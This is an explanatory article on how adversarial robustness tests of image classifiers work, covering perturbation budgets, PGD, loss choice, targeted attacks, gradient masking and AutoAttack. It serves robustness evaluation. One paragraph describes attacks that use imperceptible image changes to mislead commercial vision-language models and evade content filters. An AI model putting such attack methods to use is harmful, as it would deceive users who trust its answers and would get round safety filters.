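# Varying targets, input regions and objectives in adversarial tests of AI systems

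## What does a test with a fixed perturbation budget measure?

An adversarial test of an AI system searches for inputs on which the system fails. An ordinary benchmark reports a model's average score on a fixed sample of examples, and a model can do well on that sample while failing on inputs very close to it. Researchers first built adversarial tests for image classifiers, programs that give each picture one label from a fixed list, and later extended them to systems that write text or produce images. The usual test of a classifier fixes how far an input may change, which error to search for and which function to maximise, and the score depends on all three choices.

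An adversarial example is an input that a search has chosen to make a model fail. The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda and shifted its colour values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference, but GoogLeNet, a Google network of the time, labelled the new picture a gibbon. Reviews such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) still open their accounts of the method with that pair of images.

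Small changes to many input values can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of $n$ input values, with weights of average size $m$. If every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so at ε = 0.007 the score rises by more than a thousand times an average weight, although no single value has changed visibly. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues found them linear enough for the same approach to work. Their one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input and moves each value by ε in the direction given by the gradient's sign.

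### The region and the risk

A classifier $f$ computes one number, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the largest logit for the input $x$. To limit an attack, researchers measure the difference between the original input and the altered one with a norm. The L0 norm counts the entries that changed (for images, usually the pixels), L1 adds up the absolute changes, L2 is the Euclidean length of the difference, and L∞ is the largest absolute change to any entry. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum allowed value of the chosen norm.

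The usual perturbation budgets for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, and each allows changes that the other rules out. Each image has 3,072 colour values. Changing all of them by 8/255 is within the L∞ budget but gives an L2 length of about 1.74, far over the L2 budget. Changing a single value by 0.4 is within the L2 budget but exceeds the L∞ budget more than tenfold.

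What the test is after is the adversarial risk. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\xi\in S(x)} L(f(\xi),y)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that supplies inputs $x$ with their correct labels $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over it. The region $S(x)$ is the set of inputs that an attacker may submit in place of $x$. For an L∞ budget, it contains every $\xi$ with $\|\xi-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. $L$ is a loss. With the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the maximum is 1 if the region contains any misclassified input, so the risk is the share of inputs whose regions contain one. One minus the risk is the true robust accuracy. Since $x$ lies in its own region, robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

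### Projected gradient descent on two pixels

Nobody can check every point of the region for a large network, so a test searches for a high loss instead of computing the exact maximum. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used it both to attack networks and to train them on attacked images. Despite its name, PGD takes steps that increase the loss. The 0–1 loss is flat almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to follow, so PGD uses a surrogate, such as the cross-entropy used in training or the margin loss. The margin loss is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, so it is positive exactly when the answer is wrong.

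An invented classifier with two grey pixels shows the mechanics. Call the pixel values $a$ and $b$, and let the logits be

- cat: 2
- dog: 2a + b + 0.15
- fox: 4.1 − 3a − 2b

The two-pixel image (0.5, 0.5) shows a cat. The classifier's logits are 2 for cat and 1.65 and 1.6 for the other two classes, so it classifies the image correctly, with a margin loss of −0.35. The L∞ budget is 0.1, so each pixel can range from 0.4 to 0.6 and the region is a square.

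PGD starts at a random point in the square, say (0.53, 0.48), where dog is the closest rival and the margin loss is −0.31. The gradient of the loss is (2, 1). Both components are positive, so PGD adds 0.05 to each coordinate and reaches (0.58, 0.53), where the loss is −0.16. The next step leads to (0.63, 0.58), which is outside the square, so the projection moves the point to the nearest allowed one, (0.60, 0.58), where the loss is −0.07. One more step and projection lead to the corner (0.60, 0.60), where the loss is −0.05. PGD can't increase the loss any further within the square, and the input is still classified as cat.

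A restart repeats the procedure from a new random point. From (0.46, 0.49), fox is the closest rival and both components of the gradient are negative. The first step gives (0.41, 0.44) and a loss of −0.01. The second, after projection, gives (0.40, 0.40) and a loss of +0.10, and the classifier now outputs fox. In this square, 45% of random starts end at the fox and the rest get stuck at the dog, so a test with one start records the image as robust 55% of the time. A test with two starts finds the failure about 70% of the time, and a test with ten finds it 99.7% of the time.

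This example shows how the three choices differ. The region is $S(x)$, which contains no adversarial example if the budget is below 0.08. The target is the error that counts as success. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts. At this budget, an attack targeting "dog" fails however long it runs, while one targeting "fox" succeeds from every starting point. The objective is used only in the search and is not part of the definition of the risk under the 0–1 loss, but it still changes the result. A single FGSM step from the original image fails with the margin loss, because dog is narrowly the closest rival. With cross-entropy, which takes both rivals into account, the step produces an image classified as fox.

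### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack shows that an adversarial example exists for that image, since anyone can run the model on the altered input and check the answer. After a failed attack, there may still be an adversarial example that the search missed. Gowal and colleagues point out that the loss on a suboptimal input can't exceed the loss on the worst one, so the measured risk is a lower bound on the true risk, and measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

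An estimate of adversarial risk from a particular attack is biased in the model's favour at any sample size. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast this with ordinary test error, which is an unbiased estimate that gets more precise as the sample grows. They call the gap between true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Obscurity depends on both the model and the attack, so it may differ between attacks on the same model.

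The gap is fairly small for the classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.3, it kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Their CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 56.1% under FGSM to 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no search using only gradients would do much better, which held up reasonably well for their own models. Two years later, Gowal and colleagues reduced the digit model's accuracy to 88.21% with carefully tuned PGD, and the CIFAR-10 model's to 44.03% with MultiTargeted, a variant that aims at each wrong class in turn.

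Tests that use the gradient to search for adversarial inputs can overstate a model's robustness when its defence makes the gradient unreliable. Uesato and colleagues attacked several such defences with a search that instead estimates the slope from pairs of the model's outputs. Accuracy under attack fell from 75% to 0% for a denoising defence on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and from 75% to below 10% for PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10. The models had not changed, so the drops came from the better search.

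Overestimated robustness turned out to be a general problem. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning by hand, and ran it on more than 50 published classifiers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and a version that used slightly more computation left only one exception. For 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. AutoAttack became the standard measurement. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test for any new defence, and its results should be read that way.

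Even so, defences still get inflated scores. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed around the defence being tested, and cut the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11% at the usual budget of 8/255. A case from March 2026 shows the cause more clearly. The defence adds a dummy class for every real class and converts an answer of "dummy cat" back into "cat". AutoAttack pushes an image away from its true class and into the matching dummy class, so the final answer is still right. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed the objective so that the search moves away from both classes at once, and measured robustness fell from 58.61% to 29.52%.

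No single search method is always best. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares attacks under an L0 budget, where the attacker may set a few pixels to any value. On models trained against a gradient-based attack, that attack left 75–84% of images unbroken, while a random search left only 35–61%. On one ImageNet model where the attacker could change 50 pixels, the gradient attack did better, leaving 30.5% unbroken compared with 40.3% for random search. Each number is a valid upper bound on the share of images that no attack within the budget can break, and the lowest is the most informative. This is why evaluators run several attacks and count an image as broken if any of them breaks it.

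A few checks can show that a search for adversarial examples has failed. With a budget of 255/255, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so robust accuracy must be zero for any model that gives more than one answer. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) applied this check to small networks and measured 16% robust accuracy under one iterative attack. Mądry and colleagues found a similarly impossible result in work by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. When each pixel can change by more than 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which a classifier can give only one label. With ten equally common classes, the classifier could then be right on at most a tenth of the images.

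A certified defence comes with a proof that no input in the region changes the model's answer, so it gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that such defences were not yet competitive with adversarial training on datasets like CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets. Without a certificate, a robust accuracy of 60% means that one set of searches failed to find an input that changes the answer for 60% of the images.

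### A toy game

Norm balls, the regions that a norm and a budget define, became standard because they remove the need to label altered images by hand. An attack can generate millions of these images, and paying people to label them all is slow and expensive. If the region is small enough that the true class cannot change within it, every altered image keeps the label of its original and a computer can do the scoring. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued for L∞ because a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than the sensor's precision.

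In the lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) described testing with a fixed perturbation budget as a toy game. In his account, the budget should be as large as it can be without changing the class, so that the test covers as much of the input space as possible; the aim is not to make perturbations imperceptible. The choice of norm matters for this purpose. Goodfellow added random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a handwritten 4, which remained an obvious 4. In L2 distance, the noisy digit was 4.8 from the original, while the nearest 4 and 9 in the comparison were only 2.83 apart. In L∞ distance, the noise measured 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart, so a budget between the two allows the noise but excludes the 9.

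Clear rules led to many comparable results. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard at L∞ 8/255. The most robust of them scores 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Goodfellow had hoped in 2018 that some simple idea would win the toy game and also work outside it. By the time of the lecture, the best results came from optimising the measure directly, and they did not carry over to attacks outside the ball.

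Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) went further in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and asked whose security the game protects. They argued that a threat model should state whether the attacker needs one particular error or any error, what the attacker knows about the system and may submit to it, who moves first, and whether the game repeats. They distinguished five situations by how freely the attacker can choose inputs, and looked for a real case of each.

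| What the attacker may submit | A realistic case |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change no person could detect | None that they found compelling |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or refilmed to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks ordinary to a bystander | A disguise that fools face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
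| Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam, or malware that must still run |
| Anything at all | A stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition |

Well over fifty defence papers had assumed rules closest to the top row. The scenario they used most often was a subtly altered stop sign that misleads a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, and a car has to cope with missing signs anyway. A pirated match can also carry a visible border around the picture, because the people watching want the copyright filter to fail and will put up with the border.

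In the test set attack, an attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary images. Defended models still have this problem. Bunzel reports that the 98 CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.59 points less accurate on ordinary images than undefended models of the same or a similar architecture. Whether a defence is worth that loss depends on how often attacks come. For one ImageNet defence that Goodfellow discussed, the defended model was the better choice only if at least about 7.1% of inputs were adversarial.

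Gilmer and colleagues also tested the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues on perturbations beyond its ε = 0.3 limit. When they changed only background pixels, leaving each digit legible, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing random lines across the image also caused errors, after a median of six tries and without access to the model's internals. The classifier's 89% accuracy at ε = 0.3 was a sound measurement of its performance within that limit, but an attacker of this kind could ignore the limit.

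Goodfellow disagreed with part of the paper, and the paper includes his objection. Gilmer and colleagues treated a model with more errors on ordinary data as less secure. Goodfellow answered that for security, the number of errors matters less than how easy they are to find and repeat. He gave the example of FGSM inputs, which make up a tiny fraction of all possible images but which anyone can produce in a single step. He also thought small-norm attacks were worth studying as basic research, whether or not real attackers would use them.

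*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) has since provided a serious candidate for the table's empty top row. The paper acknowledges that cruder methods usually worked, but gives examples of people who ask a vision-language model, a system that answers questions about pictures, whether an image is genuine or which product to buy. If the altered picture looks normal to them, they have no sign that the model's confident answer is about something else, so here the harm does depend on the change being invisible. In tests on six commercial models, covering mistaken identity and the evasion of content filters, the attacks' success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

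## How do the target class and the loss function change the result?

In the two-pixel example, more than half of the random starts led PGD toward dog, a class that never has the highest score anywhere in the square. A tester can address this by changing the loss or by specifying which wrong class to target. Neither change affects the true robust accuracy, but the measured accuracy can fall by tens of percentage points.

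### Three losses for one mistake

Let $z_i$ be the logit of class $i$ and $y$ the correct class. Most attacks on classifiers climb one of these losses:

$$\text{cross-entropy}=-z_y+\log\sum_i e^{z_i}$$

$$\text{margin}=-z_y+\max_{i\neq y}z_i$$

$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of $p_y$, the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The margin loss is often called the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner, who used it in an influential 2017 attack. Croce and Hein introduced the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the largest logit, $z_{\pi_1}$, and the third largest, $z_{\pi_3}$.

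For the original two-pixel image, the logits were 2 for cat, 1.65 for dog and 1.6 for fox. Cross-entropy is then 0.87, the margin loss is −0.35, and DLR is −0.35/0.4, or −0.875. The margin loss and DLR are positive only for wrong answers, but no single cross-entropy value separates right answers from wrong ones. Here the classifier is right with only 42% of the probability on cat, while a model that gave cat 49% and dog 51% would be wrong with a lower cross-entropy of 0.71. So a search that raises cross-entropy usually produces errors, but it can also spread probability over several wrong classes while the correct class remains the most likely.

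Cross-entropy has a second weakness, which shows up if we multiply every logit by 1,000. The order of the logits stays the same, and so does every prediction. But the probability of dog drops to about $10^{-152}$, which a computer working with ordinary 32-bit numbers stores as zero. The gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x\text{CE}=(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\nabla_x z_i$$

When $p_y$ is stored as 1 and every other probability as 0, both terms of the cross-entropy gradient are zero, so PGD stops moving. The margin loss becomes −350 but still has a usable gradient. The DLR loss stays at −0.875.

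Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model that behaves this way. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing its logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work again. In their full evaluation, the model kept 79.67% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack, close to its 81.30% on unaltered images. A targeted attack using DLR reduced its accuracy to 41.16%.

Across 43 models trained against L∞ attacks, average robust accuracy under the same search was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. However, Gowal and colleagues found cross-entropy and the margin loss about equally good on most models, and Croce and Hein saw little difference on models trained against L2 attacks. The gap in the averages probably comes from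 a minority of defences with unusual logits, and a tester doesn't know in advance whether a new defence is one of them.

### Aiming at each wrong class in turn

Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack keeps PGD but replaces the loss. Each restart maximizes the logit difference $z_t-z_y$ for a different wrong class $t$. The attack is still untargeted, because any misclassification counts as a success. With ten classes, there are nine differences to maximize. For ImageNet's thousand classes, the tester can limit the attack to the few wrong classes with the highest logits.

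Gowal and colleagues explain the advantage with an example that has a one-dimensional input $x$ and three classes, where class 0 is correct. The logits are linear and the region is the interval from $x-\epsilon$ to $x+\epsilon$. The difference $z_1-z_0$ rises to the right but is still negative at the right end. The difference $z_2-z_0$ rises to the left and becomes positive before the left end, so the input can only be misclassified as class 2.

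The margin loss is the larger of the two differences, so it forms a V with its lowest point in the middle. PGD climbs to $x+\epsilon$, where the classifier is still correct, if it starts in the right half, and to $x-\epsilon$, where the classifier is wrong, if it starts in the left half. Each restart therefore succeeds half the time, and two restarts succeed with probability $1-0.5^2$, or 75%. MultiTargeted uses one restart for class 1, which fails, and one for class 2, which succeeds from any starting point, so its success rate is 100%. In a more lopsided version of the example, two restarts of ordinary PGD succeed only 25% of the time, so about 13% of starting points lead to the error.

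The result generalises to any number of dimensions. If the model is linear with $C$ classes and the region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), MultiTargeted finds the worst input in the region within $C-1$ restarts. The proof rests on the fact that the order of two maximisations does not matter:

$$\max_{\xi\in S(x)}\ \max_{t\neq y}\,(z_t-z_y)=\max_{t\neq y}\ \max_{\xi\in S(x)}\,(z_t-z_y)$$

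The left side is the largest margin loss in the region. Ordinary PGD searches for it directly, but a maximum of several linear functions is convex, like the V, and gradient ascent on a convex function can stop at a peak that isn't the highest. On the right side, each inner problem maximises a single linear function over a convex set. Such a problem has no lower peaks, so PGD solves it from any start. The largest of the $C-1$ maxima is the overall maximum, and it is positive exactly when the region contains an input that the model misclassifies.

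Gowal and colleagues measured how much this matters on random linear classifiers, with weights and biases drawn between −1 and 1. They counted only cases in which an adversarial example existed. With three classes and two restarts, ordinary PGD found one in 96.16% of a million trials, while MultiTargeted always did. Ordinary PGD always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but its success rate dropped to 92.39% when only one was. A good classifier has few reachable wrong classes, so ordinary PGD is least reliable on the models most likely to do well.

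The guarantee does not hold for deep networks in general, because $z_t-z_y$ is no longer linear in the input and can have several local maxima. Gowal and colleagues constructed a case in which ordinary PGD is more likely than MultiTargeted to find the worst input, then shifted the input slightly and got the opposite result. The guarantee still holds if the network is linear within the region. Adversarially trained networks are often nearly linear around their training images, which is a reason to expect MultiTargeted to work on them but does not prove that it will.

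The results on real models fit that explanation. In the table, ordinary PGD and MultiTargeted use the same number of gradient steps. The combined attack adds the margin loss as a tenth objective and uses about 11% more steps. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

| Model and budget | Tuned ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.36% |
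| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.07% |

On CIFAR-10 the gains are under one point, but ordinary PGD could not match them with more computation. Its results levelled off as restarts were added, and on the model of Mądry and colleagues, one restart per wrong class did better than hundreds of ordinary restarts. On MNIST, ordinary PGD was slightly stronger. Gowal and colleagues compared the gradients at random points around test images and found that they varied much more in the MNIST model than in the CIFAR-10 models. A function whose gradient varies this much has many peaks, so the number of starting points matters more than the choice of class.

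In Croce and Hein's tests of DLR, the targeted version also gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with a hundred classes) and ImageNet. For one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 48.41% with the untargeted version and 35.93% with the targeted one. Some of the difference is due to the number of runs per image, which was nine for the targeted version and five for the untargeted one. On MNIST, the untargeted version was usually stronger, as in the work of Gowal and colleagues.

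### A target as part of the threat model

MultiTargeted uses target classes to find any error at all. If a test instead requires one particular error, a model's high score is weaker evidence of robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting convention. Papers that propose attacks usually report targeted results, because an attack that can produce a chosen error can also meet the easier goal of producing any error. Papers that propose defences should report untargeted results, because a model that resists every error also resists the chosen one.

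Tests on ImageNet long chose a wrong class at random for each image and counted only that class as a success, rather than any error. With a thousand classes, the chosen one is usually far from the right one. One research group had reported that adding "denoising" blocks to a large network made it more robust under this test. Gowal and colleagues attacked the network with and without the blocks at 16/255 and accepted any error. The denoising network was still more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted. The original result may well be correct for an attacker who needs one random class, but it does not hold for an attacker who will accept any mistake. A tester who used only ordinary PGD would have missed this difference.

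### When the gradient leads nowhere

Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples within the budget but its gradient does not lead to them. Overscaled logits are one cause. Tramèr and colleagues found several others when they re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences. All thirteen were weaker than their papers had reported, although by then nearly every defence paper included an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017.

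The k-winners-take-all defense keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input changes which values are kept, so the loss consists of many small plateaus with jumps between them, and the gradient at a point reflects only the plateau it is on. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of each image to recover the overall slope. This reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy under attack from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. Plain adversarial training would have done far better, so adding k-winners-take-all made the model less robust.

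Another defence combined many networks through an error-correcting code. Its implementation applied a squashing function and then two logarithms, which made the gradients numerically unstable. The original paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, which was a warning sign because that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable steps and switched to the margin loss, which cut accuracy at the ordinary budget from 57% to below 20%. When they then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, with five restarts per class, accuracy fell below 5%.

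In a third case, changing the loss and target was enough to make the attack succeed. The defence gives each class a fixed point in an internal space and assigns an image to the class whose point is nearest. The original evaluation used the distances as logits and attacked with cross-entropy. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, so the gradient was almost useless. Rescaling the logits reduced accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues instead minimised the distance to each wrong class's point in turn, which reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%.

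### Losses that reward the wrong thing

Gradient masking makes a loss hard to maximise. Tramèr and colleagues argue that many evaluations have a deeper problem because they use an inconsistent loss, one whose higher values do not always mean a strictly stronger attack. Even a perfect optimiser may maximise such a loss without finding an adversarial example.

The clearest example from Tramèr and colleagues is a defence with one detector per class. Each detector gives the image a score, and the system answers with the highest-scoring class or rejects the image if that score is below a threshold. The defence's own adaptive attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. An attack can increase this loss without changing the answer, by raising every detector's score equally, including the correct one's. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a wrong class, raised its score until it was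 slightly ahead of all the others, and only then raised it further to avoid rejection. They repeated this for every wrong class. Robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, at a threshold where the system rejects 5% of ordinary images.

A variant of the same defence uses a separate classifier to choose a class, then runs only the detector for that class. The original attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the score of whichever wrong class's detector scored highest. If the classifier's output was "dog" while the attack was raising the score for "fox", the system could still reject the image. Targeting the same class in both stages cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

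When Tramèr and colleagues then doubled the number of steps and used ten restarts, accuracy fell by only one more point. This result and the simplicity of the defence persuaded them that further attacks would find little more. They concluded from the thirteen cases that no single attack would have worked on all the defences, and that adaptive attacks therefore cannot be automated.

### AutoAttack and its limits

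AutoAttack, released the same year, was a more optimistic attempt at a test that needs no knowledge of the defence. It runs four different searches to guard against a bad loss or a masked gradient.

| Component | How it searches | Largest shortfall on any model |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD that sets its own step size; untargeted | 89 points |
| APGD with targeted DLR | The same search, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | under 12 points |
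| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that crosses into each of nine wrong classes | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Random search using only the model's output scores, with 5,000 queries | 70 points |

APGD (Auto-PGD) starts with a step of twice the budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far. The shortfall in the last column is the gap in robust accuracy between that component and the strongest of the four. One defence had 89.48% robust accuracy under the cross-entropy component, which alone would have placed it among the most robust models in the world, but 0.00% under targeted DLR.

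Using a variety of attacks is not always enough to expose a weak defence. When Croce and Hein tested a k-winners-take-all model, FAB caused no misclassifications, Square Attack left 20.44% of images correctly classified, and all four attacks together left 18.50%. The averaging attack of Tramèr and colleagues left 0.16% on a model with the same defence at nearly the same perturbation budget.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) tried to combine the benefits of standardized and adaptive attacks. Its public leaderboard scores every model with AutoAttack to make results comparable, and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, particularly where AutoAttack's output suggests that it has overestimated robustness. Each entry gives both the model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has found, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed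 Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes. The lowest accuracy is the better estimate of robustness, but its quality depends on whether anyone has tried to attack that model.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises a different objection: AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so much that simple detectors catch nearly all of them, which makes it unrealistically strong as a benchmark and weak as a practical attack. But AutoAttack is not designed to avoid detectors. Tramèr and colleagues examined a detector that adds noise to an image and checks for unusual changes in the logits, with a claimed detection rate of 71.4%. It detects ordinary PGD easily because PGD produces abnormally confident errors. When they instead searched for an image whose logits matched those of a real photograph from another class, the detector caught 17% of the attacks, and none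 after a further adjustment for the noise. They doubted that this would work as well on an adversarially trained classifier, whose logits are harder to match. So the objection describes AutoAttack fairly, but a high detection rate against AutoAttack is little evidence that a detector would catch an attacker who knows about it.

### No best attack

Even if the right loss depends on the defence, there may still be a good default. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) looked for one in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* by taking well-known attacks apart and recombining the pieces. They combined four losses, three ways of weighting the input values, three norms, four optimisers and two on–off choices (a random start and a change of variables that keeps pixel values valid) into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They ran all of them on seven datasets that included images, phishing websites, network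 intrusions and malware. For each setting, they plotted accuracy against budget and measured how far each attack's curve lay above the lowest accuracy that any of the 576 achieved.

No attack was the strongest at every budget. Rankings changed with the norm and the dataset, and those on CIFAR-10 bore little relation to those on other datasets. Adversarial training could also change the rankings. Under an L2 budget on MNIST, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. A tester who picks an attack because it works well on undefended models may therefore end up with one of the weakest against a defended model.

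Cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of paired comparisons on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, compared with about half on the ordinary model. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that a loss works best against a model trained on attacks that used the same loss. Croce and Hein found that DLR did better on average, but their results for the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fit this suggestion. Cross-entropy reduced that model's accuracy to 44.75%, while untargeted DLR reduced it to 46.03%. DLR did better than cross-entropy only when it targeted specific classes, which reduced accuracy to 44.28%.

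Sheatsley and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks and expected that targets would not much affect which attacks did better than others. Croce and Hein's figures show that targets can affect this, so testers have to choose the target and the loss together. On one CIFAR-10 model, untargeted FAB was stronger than untargeted DLR, reducing accuracy to 45.41% compared with 46.03%. When both attacks aimed at specific classes, DLR was stronger, with 44.28% compared with 44.75% for FAB. On another model, the same change moved DLR from eight points behind FAB to one point ahead.

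### Dummy classes

The dummy-class defence that Yu and colleagues broke in 2026 changes the meaning of the model's outputs, while the standard objective stays the same. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) introduced the defence as DUCAT. DUCAT doubles the last layer of the network, so a classifier with $K$ classes has $2K$ logits, and each class $y$ gets a dummy at position $y+K$. During training, each label splits its weight between the real class and its dummy. The model learns to put ordinary images in the real class and attacked ones in the dummy. This was meant to ease the usual conflict between accuracy on ordinary images and robustness, since the network no longer has to give both kinds of image the same output.

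A standard attack counts itself successful when

$$z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i<0$$

and here the largest "wrong" logit is usually the dummy's. Suppose the logits are 3 for cat, 2 for dummy cat and 0.5 for dog. An attack that changes them to 1, 6 and 0.6 has raised the margin loss from −1 to +5, but dummy cat counts as cat, so the answer is still right. This is an inconsistent loss in exactly the sense of Tramèr and colleagues, and more steps or restarts would not help. A real failure requires some other class to beat both cat logits:

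$$\max(z_y,z_{y+K})-\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}}z_i<0$$

Yu and colleagues' results on the CIFAR-10 model support this explanation. After 100 steps, an attack with the margin loss left 73.03% robust accuracy, while PGD with cross-entropy left 62.71%. The margin loss includes only the closest rival class, so as long as that class is the dummy, it does not push the input towards any class that would count as an error, whereas cross-entropy does so at least slightly.

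Their own attack, DAWA, combines a loss for the real class with a loss for its dummy, giving more weight to the one whose logit is larger. The weight changes smoothly because an abrupt switch worked less well. Both losses are cross-entropies with the logits divided by the gap between the top two, which removes the scaling problem that led Croce and Hein to DLR. DAWA needed three steps to do better than AutoAttack did with 4,900, and after 100 steps it reduced the model's accuracy to 32.01%. A longer version, which also aims at specific wrong classes, reduced it to 29.52%, compared with 58.61% under AutoAttack. This version used ten times as many steps, so the improvement is not due to the targets alone. On CIFAR-100, the same defence kept 25.20% accuracy under AutoAttack and 10.55% under the longer version. A chart in the paper gives somewhat different values for the CIFAR-10 model (56.80%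 and 26.42%), so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the conclusion is the same with either set of values.

Yu and colleagues present DAWA as a step towards general tools for reliably evaluating this kind of defence, but the attack works only because its designers knew which logit was the dummy for which class. Tramèr and colleagues said an evaluator has to bring this sort of knowledge to each new defence. DAWA would not help with a defence that redefined its outputs in some other way.

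### Watching the search

A tester who cannot be sure that a PGD attack has found the worst input can also look at how the attack progressed. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, concludes that loss curves do not reliably indicate robustness, and that the number of steps before the first wrong answer is a better guide. Durgule recorded 20-step PGD attacks on 3,000 images for each of three small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. At a test budget of 0.2, the two adversarially trained networks had robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%, yet their average loss curves looked alike and ended at 0.388 and 0.440.

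The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks are about equally robust (72.98% and 75.26%) and should have similar loss curves. The argument from step counts has the same problem. About 85% and 89% of the images that the networks classified correctly before the attack are still classified correctly after an attack at 0.1, so the step counts can differ only for the small remainder.

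The finding about gradients holds up better, at least for these small networks. Durgule measured how closely the gradient's direction at one step matched its direction at the next, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Early in the attack, the average was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, even though the two had nearly the same robust accuracy at the budget used for the measurement. A steady gradient makes the search easier, but a tester can't use it to predict how many images will survive.

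## Do rankings hold when the size and type of perturbation vary?

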